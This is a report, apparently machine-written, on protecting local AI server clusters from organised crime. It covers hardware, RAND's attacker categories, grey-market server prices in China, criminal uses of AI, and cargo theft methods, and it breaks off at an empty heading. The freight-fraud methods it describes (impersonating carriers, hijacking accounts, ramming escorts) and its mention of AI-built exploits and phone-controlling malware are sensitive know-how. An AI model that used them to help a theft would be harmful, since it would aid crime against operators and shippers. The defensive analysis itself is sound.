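# Keeping Local AI Clusters Out of the Hands of Organised Crime

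## What a local AI cluster is and how it can be lost

An AI cluster is a set of servers, joined by a fast network, that run or train artificial-intelligence models. Unlike ordinary servers, they contain AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but GPUs also suit AI because both tasks consist mainly of simple multiplications done in parallel. A cluster often costs millions of dollars, and a criminal can profit from one without entering the building.

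The DGX B300, a server that the chip maker NVIDIA currently sells, is an example of the hardware involved. NVIDIA's product page lists eight GPUs, about 30 terabytes of internal storage and a power draw of about 14 kilowatts. According to the user guide, the server is 44 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep, and weighs 168 kg, or 123 kg in the version that takes its power from the rack. It is about the size of a travelling trunk and the weight of two grown men, so carrying it off would be awkward but not impossible. The tray that holds the GPUs slides out on rails for servicing, so an inventory that counts only whole servers can fail to show that this tray, the most valuable part, is missing.

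Each server also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller. It has its own network port, and an administrator can use it remotely to see the server's screen or attach storage. These controllers and the accounts and networks that administrators use to reach them make up the management plane. An intruder in the management plane can do much of what a person standing at the rack can do, but cannot remove the hardware.

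Servers form a cluster when switches connect them closely enough to share one job. Supermicro (2025) builds servers around the same GPUs and fits four servers, with 32 GPUs in total, into a rack. An NVIDIA design for the next generation of chips connects 64 servers with 512 GPUs in total. A local cluster is a set of linked AI servers that one operator runs at one identifiable site, either on its own premises or in rented data-centre space. The operator is the organisation responsible for the cluster's security, whether or not it owns the machines.

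The big cloud companies' hyperscale data centres are at the other end of the scale. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 GPUs, whereas one rack of four DGX B300 servers draws about 56 kilowatts. This difference in size matters for security because many protective costs do not shrink with the site. Staffing one guard post at all hours takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. That is a negligible expense for a site with 40,000 GPUs, but for a single rack it means about one full-time guard per server, which few small operators will pay for.

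Small sites also tend to have less separation between staff duties and between networks. A large operator can assign purchasing, installation, administration and holding keys to different people, so that several of them would have to agree to a theft. At a small site, two or three people may do all of these jobs, and the cluster may well share a network with the office printers. There are exceptions. An operator that rents a cage in a well-run data centre may get better guards than it could hire itself, though it then has to trust people who work for someone else.

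### Models, weights and the memory they need

A cluster works on a model, which once trained is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them using enormous amounts of text, images or other data until the model's outputs become useful. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which the chips multiply a question through the weights to produce an answer.

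Training a model costs far more than inference, which means running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that inference cost less than $5 per million tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Inference has become cheaper since. NVIDIA cites an April 2026 benchmark that puts the cost on its current chips at 24 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The two figures concern different models, and NVIDIA has chips to sell, but even the older figure is tiny compared with the cost of training. A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the training cost and pays only for inference.

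How much hardware inference takes follows from a short formula. To run at full speed, a model needs its weights in the accelerators' own memory, and

memory in bytes = (number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Bits per parameter is the precision of each number. Engineers often reduce weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which saves space but loses some accuracy. Working memory holds intermediate results and the conversations in progress, so it grows with the length of those conversations and the number of users.

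One example is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*, it has one trillion parameters and comes in 4-bit form. It uses only 32 billion of them to produce each token, but which ones it uses changes from token to token, so all one trillion normally have to be in memory. The weights need 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, and 500 GB at 4 bits.

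Nvidia gives two figures for the DGX B300's memory. The user guide lists 2.3 terabytes, based on eight GPUs with 288 GB each, while the product page lists 2.1. Supermicro labels its own figure as physical memory, so the lower number is probably what software can use. With 2.1 terabytes, one server can hold the 8-bit version with about 1,100 GB left for working memory, or the 4-bit version with about 1,600 GB left. Three of its eight GPUs could hold the 4-bit weights with some room to spare.

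Open-weight models have since grown. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 GB at 8 bits, too much for one such server, but 1,400 GB at 4 bits, which fits. A criminal group can therefore run a strong model without a data centre, using one trunk-sized machine of its own or somebody else's. A stolen copy takes up the same space as the original, so one of the server's eight main drives could hold seven copies of a 500 GB model.

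### Four kinds of loss

An operator can lose any of four things without losing the others: the machines, their computing time, the weights stored on them, and the data people have fed into them, such as customer records, medical images or passwords in a configuration file.

These losses differ most in whether anybody notices them. A stolen server leaves a gap in the rack, and stolen computing time shows up as slow jobs or a high bill if someone looks, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The owner can also buy a new server but can't recall a copied file. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently.

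For many local clusters, though, losing the weights does little harm. RAND points out that securing a particular copy of a model has no value once the model is public, so an operator that runs Kimi K2.6 as downloaded has no secret weights to protect. If the operator trains the model further on its own records, the altered weights are private and may reproduce parts of those records.

The criminal routes cause these losses in different combinations:

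| Route | Machines | Computing time | Weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in transit | Yes | Until a replacement arrives | Only if the drives already hold them | Only if the drives already hold them |
| Break-in at the site | Yes | Until a replacement arrives | If the thief can read the drives | If the thief can read the drives |
| Bribed or threatened insider | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
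| Hijacking over the network | No | Yes | If the intruder reaches storage | If the intruder reaches storage |
| Renting under a false identity | No | Paid for, perhaps, but misused | Not normally | Not normally |
| Buying under a false identity | Sold to the wrong customer | No | If a used machine has unwiped drives | If a used machine has unwiped drives |
| Copying the weights | No | No | Yes | Only what the weights have absorbed |

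An insider is a person with legitimate access who helps with a theft, willingly or under pressure. The scope of that access determines which of the four losses follow. Hijacking over the network includes LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials or exposed servers to run AI models at someone else's expense. False renters may pay the operator, but the operator loses control over what the machines are doing.

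Several of the conditional entries depend on encryption. NVIDIA fits the DGX B300 with self-encrypting drives for its main storage, but these protect the data on a stolen server only if the operator has turned on drive locking and the key is not stolen with the server.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND wrote its study about the weights of leading models and not about burglary. Its vocabulary has spread all the same. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of a task force on protecting AI companies against states, took it for granted that most of the audience had read the study. RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, according to what a single operation can draw on:

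| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or access from within |
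| OC4, leading cyber institutions | 100, from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, help from a state |
| OC5, the same at top priority | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades |

Organised crime belongs mainly under OC3. RAND's sequel on protecting research know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definition unchanged. OC3 covers operations roughly as capable as, or less capable than, ten experienced information-security professionals who work for several months and spend at most $1 million on the operation. They have "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure but no preexisting access to the organization". OC3 also covers attempts by insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have much less money and skill but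 significant access to sensitive resources. RAND's list of members includes famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

RAND groups a ransomware gang abroad with an angry technician who has a badge, though the two share hardly any methods. It acknowledges this in a note and explains that a robust defence costs about the same against each, although the measures overlap only in part. An operator who can afford only half the measures could easily buy the half that stops hackers and leave the racks unprotected from the technician.

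Not every crime group belongs in OC3. RAND uses its definitions to classify operations rather than organisations, and treats the category headings as examples. The same capable gang counts as OC2 when it scans the internet for any unlocked server and as OC3 when it spends months targeting one cluster. A gang with lorries, a warehouse and a corrupt guard, but no hackers, is harder to classify. The syndicate half of the OC3 definition mentions only information-security professionals, and people skilled in physical operations first appear in OC4, alongside state resources such as legal cover. The scale therefore rates criminals as weak in physical operations, although cargo thieves are strong in them.

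All this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 from leading AI companies, eight of them security staff, and the rest from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. It listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at weights, in nine categories from stolen credentials to military takeover. The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then showed them draft scores, took comments and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores reflect what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND disregarded any claim that known cases contradicted.

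A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point raises that limit by 20 percentage points. For OC3 attackers, RAND gives tricking staff a 5, bribery and extortion a 4 each, direct physical access a 3 and armed break-in a 1. Planting a new employee also gets a 1, so the experts apparently expected syndicates to target existing staff.

These numbers estimate an attacker's chance of completing a step that helps towards stealing weights from an average technology company with only basic protection. They are not the odds of losing a cluster. RAND defines the score in two slightly different ways, once as the chance for an arbitrary attacker in the category and once as the chance for the attacker most capable of that particular attack. In a category as mixed as OC3, the difference could be large. The 1 for armed break-in also reflects the attacker's willingness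 to try it for the sake of weights, and a gang that wants to resell the machines would weigh the risk differently. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

The experts largely agreed about hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chains, and bribery or threats. This disagreement is a problem for a small site, where these are the routes to the hardware itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in a study with 20 experts and 44 vectors, also found human routes the most worrying, though they studied research secrets, which an employee can memorise. The 2024 scores may now be too favourable to the defender. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that somebody had used an AI model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. RAND had scored finding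 and exploiting such flaws at 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, and AI tools like this could narrow that gap.

Each attacker category has a matching security level, from SL1, which can likely thwart amateurs, to SL5, which RAND says only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. The levels are cumulative, and RAND offers them as a starting point, not a compliance standard. RAND generally introduces a protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. By that rule, defences aimed specifically at an armed break-in can wait until SL4. RAND writes that eight vectors are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but not for stronger attackers, although its own scores show nine, including armed break-in.

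The nominal target against organised crime is therefore SL3, though physical security needs separate thought. SL2 is not enough because its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. But SL3 is demanding. In 2025 Thiergart informally guessed that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and those companies have security teams that no small operator can match. A local site has trouble even with SL1. RAND's only item for physical security at that level is the data centres of cloud providers, which already have guards and fences. An operator with an on-site server room has to provide its own physical security.

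## What criminals gain from AI hardware and computing time

The protection a cluster needs depends partly on why criminals would want to take it. A criminal group can resell the machines, sell their computing time, or run models for its own crimes without a provider watching. The evidence is strongest for resale, because traders quote prices openly. There is plenty of evidence that criminals use AI, but very little that they need their own hardware for it.

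### Reselling the hardware

Stolen goods usually sell at a steep discount because the buyer takes a legal risk, gets no warranty and could buy the same thing new. In China, however, a stolen AI server sells for little less than a smuggled one, which is usually the only alternative. The United States has restricted exports of NVIDIA's most powerful chips to China since 2022, and NVIDIA says it gives no service or support for unlawfully diverted systems, so a smuggled server comes without a warranty too.

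A DGX B300 server cost at least about twice as much in China as in the US. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* puts the price at more than $1.1 million in China and roughly $550,000 in the US, though the two figures seem to come from different reports. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, citing the Financial Times, compares the $1.1 million with a US price of about $400,000. The $550,000 matches what sources told Reuters in April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*.

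Prices have risen considerably since then. The November figures below come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*; Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*; and Hindustan Times, *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The latest figures come from the South China Morning Post, as cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

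| Date | Price in China, eight B300 chips | Price in the US | China ÷ US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 | TechSpot |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | Not given | Not given | Downing |
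| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | About $550,000 | 5 to 6 | Ferreira, Hindustan Times |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 | Freedom Bunker |

The Chinese price hardly moved between the last two rows. The ratio fell because the newspaper used higher American prices, which vary by server manufacturer. In late 2025 the premium was only about 14 per cent, which left little to pay for smuggling, so the strong incentive to steal these machines for China is new.

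Washington had tightened enforcement at the end of 2025, and smuggled servers became scarce. A further US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires data centres to get approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. The rule can't explain most of the price rise, because Downing reported the $2.8 million price one week before the government announced it, but it may still keep prices high. NVIDIA reportedly asked its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and one trader expected supplies in China to run out within two or three months.

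Outside China the rule had the opposite effect. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes sellers offering thousands of B300 chips they had meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. The profit therefore comes from getting a server into China, and a thief who can't do that has to sell into a well-supplied market.

These are mostly asking prices, quoted by traders who benefit when prices are high. Hindustan Times notes that nobody independently verified the online listings, and people in the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers. Several newspapers reported figures of about $3 million within a few weeks, so the general level is believable. The prices buyers actually pay are less certain, and thieves would have to share the money with whoever exports and sells the server.

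A bigger premium also makes buying servers and smuggling them almost as profitable as stealing them. At April's prices, a smuggler who bought a server legally in the US for $550,000 and sold it in China made $450,000 before expenses, while a thief made the full $1 million, more than twice as much. With a Chinese price of $3 million and the same US price, the smuggler makes $2.45 million and the thief $3 million, only 22 per cent more. Buying under a false identity is then almost as rewarding as theft, and it doesn't involve chasing a lorry. Theft keeps its advantage for groups that lack half a million dollars or can't get past a seller's checks.

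The evidence that stolen servers end up abroad is indirect. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components suggest many shipments go overseas, according to Tom's Hardware. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes David Warrick of Overhaul, a company that sells protection against freight theft, who describes international syndicates smuggling stolen goods to China, Russia and Iran. A vendor in Shenzhen said that Russians and Iranians buy NVIDIA chips from him, according to Stan, but he did not say that the chips were stolen. None of these accounts traces a particular stolen server to a foreign buyer. Some thefts need no foreign buyer, since thieves also take copper wire from data-centre suppliers, and a shortage of memory chips has made ordinary components valuable.

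Older and smaller equipment is worth stealing too, so an operator shouldn't assume that a cluster is safe because its chips are several generations old. Tom's Hardware's *five year old nvidia a100 servers triple in price in china* also reports that the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a card for a single workstation, rose from roughly 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. Unlike a whole server, the card can be carried out in a rucksack.

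### Selling computing time

A criminal can also make money from a cluster without moving it. In late November 2026, an hour on a B300 chip cost $7.19 in the US, down from $7.72 in October, according to the price tracker Liquid Compute, cited by Freedom Bunker. At that price, eight chips cost $57.52 an hour, or about $1,380 a day. An eight-chip server in constant use would bring in about $504,000 a year, close to its purchase price.

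A hijacker would make much less money. Selling all of one server's time for 30 days at the full market price would bring in about $41,000, and customers would probably want a discount for dealing with a criminal. The machine itself might sell for $3 million in China, more than 70 times as much. Computing time can't be stored, so the hijacker needs steady customers, and the income stops as soon as the operator notices. But hijacking requires no lorry, warehouse or smuggler, and an intruder who has worked out how to enter one cluster may be able to enter others the same way.

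The value of hijacked computing time also depends on how hard it is to rent a machine legitimately. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and that some renters were subletting parts of their clusters. Subletting matters for security because the customer who signed the contract may not be the person using the machines.

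By November the shortage had eased in some places. Data centres in Asia were trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and prices had dipped, but in China prices were still rising. One reseller told the South China Morning Post that rents for B300 servers had gone up by nearly 10 per cent since the middle of the month, and another had none to rent. Chinese buyers can use a server's computing time over the internet without having to get the server through customs. A hijacked American cluster could therefore in principle supply that market, though none of these reports describes a gang doing so.

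There is better evidence of a trade in access to finished AI services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes intermediaries who provide anonymous access to premium versions of commercial models. They register accounts automatically, use up the free trials and switch to new accounts. This shows that people will go to some trouble for cheap AI that nobody can trace to them. Most of them seem to want the answers and have no interest in running a server.

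### Running models for the group's own crimes

Police agencies have documented much criminal use of AI. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, describes an "online fraud epidemic". According to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*, Europol found that criminals increasingly use generative AI to tailor scams to their victims and automate fraud, and that production of synthetic child sexual abuse material is increasing. Sexual extortion is also rising, though the article does not say how much of the rise is due to AI.

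Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime found that cloned voices and live video deepfakes enable new forms of fraud, extortion and identity theft, SecurityWeek reports. It also found that AI had significantly increased the amount of abuse material online and made it harder for investigators to analyse the images and identify offenders.

Criminals who are not specialist hackers also use AI. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism* lists AI among the tools that the EU's most threatening criminal networks use to expand their operations at less risk to themselves. The idea of AI systems committing crimes with hardly any human involvement is a forecast, which eucrim's *IOCTA 2026* lists in the forward-looking part of Europol's assessment.

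This evidence shows that criminals use AI, but gives little information about whose machines they use. They don't need a cluster to clone a voice or produce a well-written scam message.

In May 2026 Google's analysts reported that they had, for the first time, found attackers with a zero-day exploit that the analysts believed an AI model had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Well-known cybercrime groups had planned to use this one against many targets at once. It let an intruder who already had a valid user name and password get round two-factor authentication in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. This matters to cluster operators because such tools belong to the management plane.

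The analysts were highly confident that the attackers had used an AI model, because the code had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. They did not believe the model was Google's own, Gemini, but did not name another. It could have been a commercial service or an open-weight model on the criminals' own machine, so it is unclear whether the attackers had any AI hardware.

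A second example, PROMPTSPY, did depend on a provider. This malicious software for Android phones sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions about where to tap. It uses Flash-Lite, a version of Gemini that Google built to be fast and cheap, so even software that operates a phone by itself didn't need the most capable model. Google could disable the resources behind PROMPTSPY, which it could not have done if the attackers had run the model themselves.

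Google's main findings include no confirmed case of a criminal group running its own large cluster, and the uses that Europol reports don't require one. But Google sees misuse of its own services and intrusions that its staff investigate, and a gang with a private server might leave no trace in either. A large cluster would be harder to hide, because 64 servers like the DGX B300 would draw about 900 kilowatts before cooling. A single server draws 14 kilowatts, which a small workshop could account for. Operators should consider the possibility of a gang-run cluster, although present evidence doesn't show that running one is an established criminal practice.

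A gang that ran its own models would also be limited to those it could download or steal. Criminals go to some trouble to reach premium commercial models, which suggests that open-weight models don't meet all their needs, though convenience must explain part of it. The gap between the two kinds of model probably matters most for hard technical work, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and least for writing a convincing message. Legitimate customers do find open-weight models useful, since SemiAnalysis names demand for them as one reason chips were so scarce.

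### What one server could produce

The rent gives a rough way to estimate how much text an eight-GPU server could process with an open-weight model:

tokens per hour = server cost per hour ÷ cost per token

The DeepSeek-R1 benchmark, at 24 cents per million tokens, gives about 240 million tokens an hour, or 5.8 billion a day. RAND's older limit of $5 per million gives 11.5 million an hour, or 276 million a day. Both figures are inferred from prices, not measured speeds.

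The higher figure is probably too high. A rental price includes the provider's profit, and the benchmark may be based on a lower hourly cost. If that cost was half the rent, the server would process 2.9 billion tokens a day. The server would also need many simultaneous requests to keep all its chips busy. The lower figure is probably too low for a new server, because RAND's estimate dates from 2024 and was an upper limit on cost. This method can't give a much more exact estimate than a few hundred million to a few billion tokens a day.

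In a scam compound, a gang houses workers, many of them held by force, who spend their days messaging victims. If each reply uses 2,000 tokens, mostly to reread the conversation so far, then even at the low figure of 276 million tokens a day, one server could write 138,000 replies a day. That is as many as 276 workers would write at 500 each. The gang would still have to find enough victims and launder their money, so computing power is unlikely to be what limits it.

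Renting this server for a day costs about $1,380, but the same 276 million tokens would cost about $66 at the benchmark's 24 cents per million, before any profit for the provider. A gang whose requests look harmless can save money by paying per token instead of running its own server. A private server makes sense for a group that would keep it very busy, or one whose requests a provider would block or report. People who produce abuse material are the clearest example, but even they don't need a cluster, because open-weight image generators can run on a single gaming card.

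### The case for denying chips

Governments have a larger reason than fraud to worry about who holds AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips with uranium and argues that states which secured uranium could enforce rules on nuclear technology and limit its spread. Computing power has a similar role in AI, because what an actor can do depends on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Chips are also physical objects, so states can monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features built into the chips to check where they are.

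The "rogue actors" in this argument are terrorist groups and small pariah states, and the dangers are biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Gangs that want money are not included, but they could still supply chips to those who are, as the Shenzhen vendor's account of his Iranian customers suggests. The argument therefore applies to organised crime mainly as a smuggler of chips and only weakly as a user of them.

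Criminals can do without large numbers of chips by using small models. The comparison with uranium fails here because a bomb needs a minimum quantity of enriched material that is hard to obtain, whereas a single server can hold a trillion-parameter model with room to spare. Smaller models need far less, and people already modify gaming processors to run them. An inventory of data-centre chips would not include those machines.

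As Hendrycks and colleagues could reply, the number of chips still matters for anyone who wants to run thousands of AI agents or train a new model, but the recorded attacks are much smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a North Korean hacking group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws and test attacks on them. Five thousand prompts of 10,000 tokens each would total 50 million tokens, less than a fifth of what one server could process in a day on the low estimate. For this kind of work, the quality of the model probably limits an attacker more than the number of chips does.

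Criminals can also rent computing time. The $1 million that RAND assumes a crime syndicate can spend on one operation would rent an eight-GPU server for almost two years, so such a group has no need to steal one. A rule that covers only chip ownership will not address renting. The US government reached a similar conclusion about China and extended its controls to remote access, but the new rule concerns Chinese AI companies and large groups of chips, so it would not cover a gang that rented eight chips under a false name. Shortages like those in early 2026 can hinder the gang, as can a provider that checks its customers, but neither is a dependable barrier when renters sublet to people the provider has never met.

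Criminals can use stolen or disposable accounts to access the best commercial models without having any chips. But the provider runs the model, so it can look for suspicious requests and close the account. Intermediaries make it harder to tell who is using it. Hendrycks and colleagues include both this kind of monitoring and protection for model weights in their strategy, so they don't expect chip controls to work alone.

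A more modest version of their argument survives. Denying criminals chips can force them to choose between a weaker model that they run in private and a stronger one that a provider can monitor, though it will not keep AI away from them. Having to choose would barely hinder a fraudster, but it could hinder a group that needs the most capable models for an attack no provider would knowingly assist. How much it hinders such a group depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so the argument weakens as that gap closes. It would also fail if the group could steal the weights of a closed model and run them on a single server.

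Export controls that deny chips to China also give thieves an incentive that works against the policy. The controls make B300 servers scarce there, so one stolen from a lorry in California may be worth several times its retail price. Reliable tracking of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues propose could lower that price, but only if it made a stolen server less useful to its buyer or easier for investigators to recover.

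## Theft of AI hardware in transit

An AI server is easier to steal in transit than after it is installed. It is already crated and loaded on a vehicle, and several companies handle it within a few days, some of which have never worked together before. Most of the thieves in the recent cases did not need to threaten anyone or break in, because somebody handed them the load.

### Custody from factory to rack

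The chip maker sends GPUs to a company that builds them into servers. The servers go by air or road to a distributor's warehouse, and from there to the operator. For the last leg, the seller often uses a freight broker, a firm that owns no lorries and finds a trucking company, or carrier, for each load. The carrier's driver signs for the crates and may leave them overnight in a yard or pass them to a second carrier before they reach a loading dock, where the operator's staff or an installer takes over. The paperwork records each handover by company name, but somebody at the dock still has to decide whether the driver works for that company.

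Thieves have stolen hardware at several of these points. In December 2024 they took more than $7 million in NVIDIA chips from a California warehouse within a day of the scheduled delivery to a Supermicro site in San Jose, Rogelberg reports. Two pallets of gaming graphics cards worth about $470,000 disappeared from São Paulo's international airport the day after they cleared customs, and police suspect three airport workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*.

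The theft in Reno, Nevada, on 3 July 2025 required no false identity. According to HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist*, a lorry from the logistics company Ceva brought a trailer from Sacramento to a small carrier's lot after closing time, on the eve of a public holiday. The lot had no fence, guard or staff. Somebody hitched the trailer to another tractor unit and left with about $15 million in goods, mostly AMD chips and Apple products. Ceva had given up custody and the carrier had not yet taken it, so neither company was responsible for the load that night. A manager noticed the theft the next morning, and the trailer was later found empty in California.

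A small operator can't supervise most of this chain, but it can negotiate where it takes on the risk of loss. If that happens at the seller's dock, the operator bears the loss of any hardware stolen on the way. If it happens at the operator's door, the seller bears that loss and has a reason to choose the carrier carefully, although the operator would still have to wait for replacement servers.

### Impersonating a carrier

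The freight trade has known about fictitious pickups for years. According to Fortune (2015), the thieves start on load boards, websites where brokers list loads that need a carrier. The listings don't name the goods, but a high insurance minimum, a request for a team of drivers or an origin in a technology district can indicate that a load is valuable. The thieves use false credentials to pose as a carrier and win the job. They then send their own lorry to the warehouse, where the staff load it, and days can pass before the owner discovers the theft.

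Tom's Hardware reports that in Oakland in August 2026, thieves posing as a food transport company collected six pallets of NVIDIA hardware worth $11.4 million. Their lorry left for Texas on 29 August, and investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County, in Southern California. The Oakland police received a report only on 13 September, 15 days after the lorry left, and had announced no arrests when the article appeared. The drive to Texas takes a few days, so the thieves probably had more than a week's start on the police.

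Brokers have since bought software that screens carriers for signs of fraud, and thieves have adapted. The Verisk release *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) describes the two main methods seen by CargoNet, a Verisk subsidiary that collects reports of cargo theft. Thieves either steal a real carrier's login details or buy the carrier outright. An American carrier works under a federal registration number, and brokers judge unfamiliar carriers partly by the record attached to that number. Owners sell such companies through social media, online marketplaces and specialised agents, with little regulation. A gang that buys one gets its number and a record of years of honest deliveries, so software that looks for a good history will find one.

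The California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of stolen network switches, worth $550,000, that Celestica had built for Meta. Sergeant Omar Morales said the thieves had posed as a carrier using falsified documents, TechSpot reports. Prosecutors have also charged eight people with impersonating carriers in Pennsylvania, Virginia and New Jersey to steal nearly $5 million in freight. That case did not involve AI hardware, as FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* points out, but a fictitious pickup works the same way for servers as for other freight.

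### Taking over an account

Thieves can also operate from inside a real company's systems. They have broken into the systems of brokers and carriers since at least 2024, according to the FBI's public warning of 30 April 2026, *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging*. Transport Topics' *Cyber Cargo Theft Cases Surging, FBI Warns* reports that these intrusions typically begin with an email that seems to come from a broker and contains a link, supposedly to an agreement or a complaint about poor service. The link leads to an imitation website, where the victim downloads a file that installs ordinary remote-support software. The thieves use this software to control the victim's computers.

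The hackers can then see which loads are valuable, bid for them in the victim's name and answer questions from the victim's own email address. A broker who checks only whether the address is genuine will not detect the fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Hackers, Crime Rings Team Up to Steal Cargo, Research Shows* (2025) reports that the security company Proofpoint had "high confidence" that the hackers worked with organised crime groups. This is plausible because the thefts also require people to unload the lorries.

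The driver may not know that the load is being stolen. Thieves who win a contract to haul a load can hire an honest carrier to take it to a warehouse of their choice (double-brokering) and then move it to another vehicle (cross-docking). Some crews instead demand a ransom for revealing where the load is, according to Particle.news' *FBI Warns of Surge in Cyber-Enabled Cargo Theft*.

In a newer variant, thieves change where a load is delivered rather than who carries it, so the carrier, the driver and the lorry can all be genuine. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Holds Steady in Q3* describes criminals who used the right names and shipment details to redirect loads that had never been assigned to them. In September 2026 Verisk warned that checks that stop once the broker has picked a carrier will miss a thief who changes the delivery address after pickup.

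### Ramming the escort

Some owners pay for an escort car to follow a valuable load. In 2026 WIRED and NBC News each reported two thefts in which another vehicle hit the escort and the lorry drove on without it. Secondary accounts of the two reports match in some details and differ in others:

| | WIRED | NBC News |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Both from Silicon Valley to Southern California | One to Fayetteville, Georgia; one from California to Texas |
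| Load | Data-centre gear worth millions of dollars | Server equipment worth $13 million; rack components worth about $10 million |
| Escort | Private security staff in unmarked cars | Off-duty police officers among the escorts of the Georgia load |
| Attack | One car rear-ended, one spun off course | A vehicle hit the escort in each case |
| Investigator quoted | Gerardo Pachuca | Gerardo Pachuca |

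The WIRED details come from a passage in Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) and from TechSpot, and the NBC details from IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. The two reports probably describe the same pair of thefts, since they share the investigator, the number of thefts and the trick. The main reason for doubt is that they give different destinations. But Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, also based on NBC's report, places the $13 million theft around the Mojave Desert, which a lorry from Silicon Valley to Georgia could well cross, and WIRED may have given only the escorted part of the journey. None of the accounts says the thefts are the same, so the safest count is at least two such thefts.

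The evidence for the two thefts WIRED reported is also weaker than the headlines suggest. Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective who now works as a consultant, had heard about them from law enforcement and withheld identifying details. According to Tom's Hardware, WIRED asked five state and local agencies about the thefts but could not confirm them. Two other people in freight security had heard of such attacks, one from an escort company and one from police sources. NBC's report adds cargo values and destinations, but it is not fully independent because it also relies on Pachuca.

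All three men believe that the lorry drivers may have been involved, and Pachuca says that both carriers' registration numbers had recently changed hands. If they are right, the collision was the last step of a carrier fraud. The thieves already had the load, the lorry and the driver, and only the people in the car behind could still see where the lorry went.

### What the theft figures measure

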